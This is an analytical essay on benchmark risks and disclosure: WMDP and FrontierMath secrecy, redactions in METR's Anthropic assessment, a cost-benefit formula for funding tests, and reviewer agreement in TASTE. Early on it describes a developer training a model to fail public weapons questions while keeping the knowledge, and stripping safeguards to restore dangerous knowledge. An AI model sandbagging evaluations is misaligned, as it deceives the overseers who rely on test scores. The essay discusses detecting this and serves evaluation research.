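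A hostile government, or a criminal who has downloaded an open model, might want the model to score high on a test of dangerous knowledge. One person who worked on WMDP worried about somebody using it to make a model better at bioweapons. Its few thousand filtered multiple-choice questions are poor training material compared with the scientific literature, but they could still help measure progress. Someone could try several ways of stripping out a model's safeguards and use WMDP to see which restored the most knowledge. Removing the most dangerous questions doesn't prevent this, because the milder ones measure nearly the same thing.

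A dishonest developer may also want a low score. If the questions are public, it can train its model to fail those questions and leave the dangerous knowledge in place. In 2025 Coefficient Giving asked researchers to study how easily a developer could do this without anyone noticing, and whether the change would carry over to other tests. A private set like WMDP's 122 questions can help detect it. If a model scores 30% on the published biology questions and 65% on the private ones, the gap is about eight standard errors, far too large to be luck. So a weapons test needs private questions even if no developer would try to score high on it.

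### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Epoch AI kept nearly all of FrontierMath's problems private when it announced the benchmark in November 2024. The problems were harmless, so the only good reason to hide them was to keep developers from training models on them. After OpenAI announced o3's 25% score in December, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and it later confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions.

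Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about this. Epoch AI said its contract had stopped it from disclosing the arrangement until around the time OpenAI announced o3, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 of them from OpenAI, and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on any of the problems.

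Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its word, but a company can gain from private problems without training on them. It could run FrontierMath on ten versions of a model and keep the best, or read the problems to learn which branches of mathematics to train its models on. Google and Anthropic could do neither. When Epoch AI tested the public release of o3 in April 2025, the model scored only about 10%. That is not evidence of cheating, because OpenAI had used an earlier version of o3 and more computing power, and Epoch AI had changed the problem set. Still, independent results on the day of OpenAI's announcement would have prevented months of suspicion.

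The benchmark's makers could have prevented most of this dispute by naming the sponsor from the start and giving every developer the same access. OpenAI might then have been less willing to pay, so a philanthropy that wants a test to be fair to all developers has good reason to cover the whole cost itself.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's November 2026 assessment, saying it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic had given METR scores for unreleased models, figures from training and interviews with researchers from August 12 to October 29, but METR did not use the unreleased models itself.

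METR could still publish its main conclusions. It had also secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. The report lists the important kinds of evidence that METR could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed was uncertain, and a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised its staff. Brinsa reports that METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other assumptions about how hard the tasks were gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the scores about equally well. Progress that used to take a year would take about 11 months at the lowest of these rates and about four at the highest. The public would need more than the benchmark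 scores to rule out the lowest rate, and much of METR's other evidence is not public.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions also cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks, the things that might stop progress from speeding up further. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. An account of what limits Anthropic's research would be very useful to forecasters judging how long the speed-up might last, and just as useful to rivals deciding where to invest. That makes Anthropic's stated reason plausible, but the company would want to keep the analysis from its competitors even if it didn't care about acceleration.

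### Hidden doubts and unchecked judgments

A public report can also leave out a company's doubts about its own conclusions. In August 2026 Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version expressed less certainty, according to Brinsa. Its best estimate was slightly below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

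The difference between 1.97 and 2 is small, but it was close to an important threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but also concludes that those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers could not have learned how narrow the margin was from the public report alone. They found out only because Anthropic had shown METR the private version, which is a good argument for letting an outsider compare the public and private versions.

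Cotra argued in September, before METR published its assessment, that evaluators should share as much of their evidence as they can. Outside scientists could then form their own opinions and judge whether the evaluators did their job well. She added that AI companies mostly learn about one another's safety work from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. A company that cuts technical detail to avoid helping its rivals build stronger models may also stop them from copying its safety methods.

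She accepts some limits. When METR investigated a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it published its methods but not its prompts or code. Readers still had most of the evidence. In the Anthropic case, METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

You can't tell from a company's formal power to redact how much it will remove. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. But the review was fairly light and drew only on the company's internal risk report, so it probably contained fewer secrets than a deeper review would. Readers can accept many redactions like those in METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, which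 covered details of a safety checklist, some long extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Lucas Sato of METR said that none of them affected the conclusions.

### Who may see the full version

In Europe and California, the rules on advanced AI allow redactions but give officials some access to what companies leave out. Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice give full risk reports to the EU's AI Office, but may remove material from their published summaries if it would weaken safeguards or expose commercial secrets. California's law, in force since January 2026, lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. Neither set of rules specifies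 which biology questions are safe to publish in a benchmark, so benchmark makers still depend mainly on expert reviewers and export-control lawyers.

Companies can also show a trusted outside reader what they withhold from the public. In October 2025, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might sabotage people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) could therefore report publicly on both the redactions and the risk. A year later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything because some information would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive.

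This works only if the trusted readers can keep secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models, and in May had tried to reach internal data through a part of its system it had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Coefficient Giving had warned in 2025 that rising security requirements would make it harder for outside evaluators to get access. Small groups may be unable to afford proper protection, which would leave the checking to a few large ones.

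A committee of Britain's House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full METR assessment on November 27, 2026. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on December 4 because the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing.

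The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day with a request for a confidential copy by December 11. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that this didn't prevent Anthropic from showing it to members of Parliament. That is a strong answer to Anthropic's reason, since the committee doesn't train AI models. The report could still leak, however. If each reader had a 0.5% chance of leaking it, the risk would be about 10% with 20 readers and 2.5% with five. Anthropic could reduce the risk further by letting a few members read the report in a locked room, with a technical adviser to explain it.

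## Applying the criteria together before release

Anthropic and the House of Commons committee are arguing about existing results, but a funder has to weigh a test's benefits and harms before anyone has built it. The criteria often conflict, and writing them as a single calculation helps the funder see which guesses the decision depends on.

### One inequality

A test should do more good than harm if:

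*d* × *B* × (1 − *u*) > *a* × *t* × *c* × (1 − *w*)

The left side is the expected benefit, where *d* is the chance that a result changes a decision, *B* is the benefit if it does, and *u* is the chance that the decision-maker would have learned as much from another test. The right side is the expected harm from acceleration, where *a* is the chance that developers or investors take up the test, *t* is the number of days by which this hastens very capable AI, *c* is the harm per day, and *w* is the chance that developers would have had an equally good target anyway.

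A funder who knows which decision is at stake can calculate *d* × *B* directly with the value-of-information formula. She should subtract from *t* the days of any later slowdown of the kind Christiano described. Someone who welcomes faster AI would make *c* negative, so any test with some benefit would pass.

*B* and *c* often depend on the same belief. A funder who comes to think an AI catastrophe would be twice as bad as she had assumed should double *c*. She should also double *B* for a test that helps prevent the catastrophe, so her decision about that test stays the same. For a test that only helps a ministry plan job training, *c* doubles but *B* doesn't change, so the case for funding it is weaker.

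### Four invented proposals

Suppose a funder would pay $7.3 billion for an extra year to prepare for very capable AI, or $20 million a day. She receives four proposals:

- The debugging suite is a public set of 2,000 broken programs, and a program scores the repairs.
- The research test gives an AI agent weeks to do original AI research. Experts judge the work, and the tasks stay private.
- The novice trial randomly assigns beginners in a laboratory to work with or without AI.
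- The virology set has 300 questions, which its makers share with qualified researchers on request.

| | Debugging suite | Research test | Novice trial | Virology set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance a result changes a decision (*d*) | 5% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Benefit if it does (*B*) | $40m | $200m | $150m | $100m |
| Chance of learning as much anyway (*u*) | 80% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Expected benefit | $0.4m | $24m | $18m | $6m |
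| Chance of adoption (*a*) | 60% | 15% | 2% | 10% |
| Days by which AI is hastened (*t*) | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of an equally good target anyway (*w*) | 90% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Expected harm from acceleration | $2.4m | $12m | $0.2m | $1m |
| Expected damage from leaked questions | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1m |
| Net value | −$2m | $12m | $17.8m | $4m |
| Size of the grant | $1m | $3m | $5m | $0.5m |

The inequality leaves out misuse, so the virology set needs the extra line for leaks. That line is based on an assumed 1% chance of a leak that does $100 million of damage.

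The numbers are invented, but there is evidence about some of them. Developers already have plenty of debugging tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial benchmark of 206 tasks from 14 data suppliers, and its 11 subjects include software engineering and AI that improves itself. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) notes that some data companies sell tasks specifically for self-improvement. So *w* should be fairly high for the research test too.

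The chance of changing a decision is harder to estimate. In one encouraging case, described in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside test led OpenAI to change its model before release. SecureBio got access to the model on October 26 and found that an early version, with the outer safety filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. The benefit may have been modest, since versions with the full safeguards had refused all along.

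Companies can also respond differently to similar results. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Anthropic's Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic had not released Mythos, but OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 and relied on safeguards to block dangerous uses. A funder who knew both scores in advance could not have worked out both decisions from them.

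On these figures, the novice trial does the most good, and only the debugging suite fails. The suite's expected harm is a fifth of the research test's, but it still outweighs the benefit because people would learn so little from the suite that they wouldn't otherwise know. If money is short, the order changes, because each dollar granted to the virology set brings $8 of net value, compared with $4 for the research test and $3.60 for the novice trial.

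### Changing the least certain numbers

Nobody knows how much it costs to bring AI progress forward by a day, or by how many days a test would do so. The table shows how the net value of each proposal, in millions of dollars, changes with these and other guesses.

| Change | Debugging suite | Research test | Novice trial | Virology set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.0 | 12.0 | 17.8 | 4.0 |
| A day costs $5m instead of $20m | −0.2 | 21.0 | 18.0 | 4.8 |
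| A day costs $60m | −6.8 | −12.0 | 17.4 | 2.0 |
| The research test hastens AI by 3 days | −2.0 | 20.4 | 17.8 | 4.0 |
| The research test hastens AI by 30 days | −2.0 | −12.0 | 17.8 | 4.0 |
| Every result is half as likely to change a decision | −2.2 | 0 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| The trial has a 3% chance of changing a decision | −2.0 | 12.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 |

The novice trial and the virology set pass in every row. The trial ranks higher unless its chance of changing a decision falls below about 3.5%. The research test can rank anywhere from first to last depending on *t* and *c*, so a funder who ranks it confidently is probably too certain about those values.

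The debugging suite would barely pass if there were a 99% chance that developers would have an equally good target anyway. The research test's net value depends on who else would have had the results. If *w* is 90% because companies have such tests in-house, the net value rises to $21 million, since developers learn little from the published results while everyone else learns a lot. If equally good tests are about to become public, *u* is also 90% and the net value is only $1 million.

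Errors in the inputs also compound. Suppose each of the seven inputs has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of two of the truth, and the errors are independent and as likely to be high as low. The chance that benefit really exceeds harm is then 99% for the novice trial, 65% for the research test and 16% for the debugging suite. More careful arithmetic would do little to settle the research test, because the uncertainty comes from the inputs.

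### Where the criteria conflict

A continuous scale shows forecasters gradual progress, but partial credit also makes a test more useful for training. This conflict is easier to manage with a private test, because training requires a score for every attempt, while forecasters can work with an average every few months. The research test's judges could rate each attempt from 0 to 100 and publish only the average, keeping the individual scores and marking rules secret. That wouldn't work for the debugging suite, because anyone who downloads it can count how many checks a repair passes.

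Keeping a test's tasks private makes the test harder to train on but less persuasive. Suppose publishing the research test's tasks would raise the chance of changing a decision from 20% to 25%, because skeptics could read them, but would also raise the chance of adoption from 15% to 45%. The expected benefit would rise to $30 million and the expected harm to $36 million, so the tasks should stay private. The makers could make the private test more persuasive by letting two or three respected skeptics, chosen before the first run, inspect everything.

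Realistic tasks can delay a warning, because a model may fail every weeks-long research task until shortly before it can do most of them. In 2023 Open Philanthropy suggested adding simpler tasks that mimic parts of the hard ones, such as copying a Harvard login page as one step in stealing a password. These simpler tasks test component skills, so they bring back the problem that end-to-end tasks were supposed to avoid. Running them privately, and more often than the full task, is a reasonable compromise.

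Simple, artificial tasks don't guarantee a warning either. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, every leading AI system it tested scored below 1%, according to R&D World. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* later reported that the model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning between requests. A funder who had expected the games to stay useful for several years would have been badly wrong. The gap between the two later scores came from the software, not the difficulty of the games.

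### How well grant reviewers agree

Someone has to supply numbers like these, and research on grant review gives reason to worry that they would do it badly. In *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), Cole, Cole and Simon had new reviewers assess 150 proposals submitted to the US National Science Foundation. They concluded that whether a proposal was funded depended about half on its quality and its authors, and half on which reviewers it happened to get.

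Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) got a worse result in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. The reviewers did not agree on which applications were better. All 25 had eventually won funding, so reviewers would presumably agree more about a mixture of good and terrible applications. But a funder spends most of her effort choosing among plausible proposals.

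### TASTE

The closest evidence from AI safety comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI models can judge safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience gave the proposals overall scores from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each group of three proposals independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

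Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the scores of the pair who had not been in the same discussion. Before discussion, agreement was 53%, about the level expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement was 68% when the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, which happened in only 65 of 353 comparisons.

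The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure is 83%. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, with a margin of error of about 10 points because there are so few pairs. Every other model in the study scored close enough to 50% for chance to explain the result.

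The 77% therefore applies to clear cases. A funder who takes it as the reliability of expert judgment in general will be far too optimistic, since agreement across all the proposals was close to chance. However, a reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, so a grantmaker with a week might do better.

In 17% of the disagreements in the recorded discussions, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 6% both found it confusing, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. A week for careful reading and better writing would help with those. Another 23% came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would generalize, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. More time may not settle these disagreements, and differing guesses about *t* and *c*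 seem more like them than like misreadings.

None of this measures how well people predict acceleration. The researchers judged which proposal was better safety research, not what developers would do with the results. *TASTE* also compared their judgments only with one another's. Experts can agree and all be wrong, and nobody can yet compare a set of predictions about acceleration with what happened. A funder can reasonably conclude from *TASTE* that confident judgments about large differences deserve more trust than other judgments. The difference between the novice trial and the debugging suite is that large, but the difference between the research test and the virology set may not be.

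The low model scores are a reason not to leave the screening to AI yet, but future models may score well enough to do it. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, Fable 5 agreed with 69% of the labels. It did worse when both proposals answered the same question, apparently in part because it gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question.

### An argument about TASTE's own effects

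*TASTE* was itself a test with possible side effects. One reader objected that it was almost the same as a benchmark for general research taste, which Anthropic could then train its models to do well on. One of its makers replied that training towards one benchmark of hard-to-check judgment probably doesn't improve such judgment in general, because otherwise models would already be much stronger. The same person added that 92 pairs are few, that the method of collecting better labels would be the main contribution, and that developers might well discover that method anyway.

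In terms of the inequality, the reply is that *t* is small and *w* is large. Both claims are plausible, but neither is quantified. The maker also conceded that judgment might generalize better in future, and that a large collection of such benchmarks would help developers find the training methods that generalize. Tests that each look harmless could together be a good guide to training, so a funder should estimate *t* for the collection as well as for each test.

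### Paying for a pilot first

A funder who can't predict these things can arrange to decide later, when she knows more. Suppose there is a 25% chance that an AI grader could mark the research test as reliably as the experts. Developers could then train cheaply on similar tasks, and the test would hasten AI by 25 days. Otherwise it would hasten AI by five days, so the average is 10 days, as before. The test's net value is −$6 million if the AI grader is that reliable and $18 million if it isn't.

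If she pays for the whole test now, the expected value is $12 million. If she could first learn from a small pilot which case she is in, she would continue only in the good one, for an expected value of $13.5 million. The pilot is worth up to $1.5 million, not counting the part of the grant she might save. A pilot with three tasks, a few attempts at each, and marks from both experts and an AI grader would probably cost far less. AI graders are improving, so she should repeat the check before release.

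A pilot can also show that models can already do the tasks. As Greg Burnham of Epoch AI recommends, the pilot should begin with someone trying a task on a model by hand, before anyone spends six months building software.

### Deciding on release after seeing results

The funder can also postpone deciding what to publish until after a private first run. The research test's makers would then know whether models score 2% or 60%, and whether the records of the attempts contain a useful new method. They could publish everything, publish only the average score, or brief officials and wait.

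SecureBio worked in this order with GPT-6.2 Astra. It gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days after getting access and the final report on November 13, so OpenAI had time to act on the problem. It then published its summary on December 2, about two weeks after the model's release.

If a funder publishes reassuring scores and withholds alarming ones, the published record will make AI look weaker than it is. Once readers notice, they will assume the results are bad whenever the funder publishes nothing. The funder can limit this by announcing that the test exists, setting a date by which the average score will be published, and stating beforehand what would justify a delay. An outside person should decide whether a result meets that standard, because both the funder and the developer may have reasons to hide it.

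### Terms, forecasts and reviewers

Funders should settle these rules before any money changes hands, as Epoch AI's trouble over FrontierMath showed. A grant agreement can state who owns the tasks, which developers may see them, how many runs each may have, and whether the grantee may later sell the tasks or a training environment based on them. It can also guarantee the grantee's right to name its sponsors. These terms bind only the grantee and can't stop developers from imitating the debugging suite, so they are much more useful for the research test and the virology set.

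Adoption forecasts recorded before the grant and scored afterwards would gradually replace guesses about *a*. Reviewers should also write down their estimates of the other inputs, separately and before they talk. If one puts *t* at half a day and another at 50 days, an average would hide that nobody knows *t*, which is the most important fact about the proposal. They could then discuss the gap, give second estimates and say how confident they are, since confidence after discussion distinguished the more reliable judgments in *TASTE*.

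Outside reviewers help more with some proposals than others. If each of three independent reviewers is right 77% of the time, a majority will be right 87% of the time. If each is right 53% of the time, the majority will be right only about 54% of the time. For a proposal as uncertain as the research test, the funder would probably do better to spend the reviewers' fees on the pilot.
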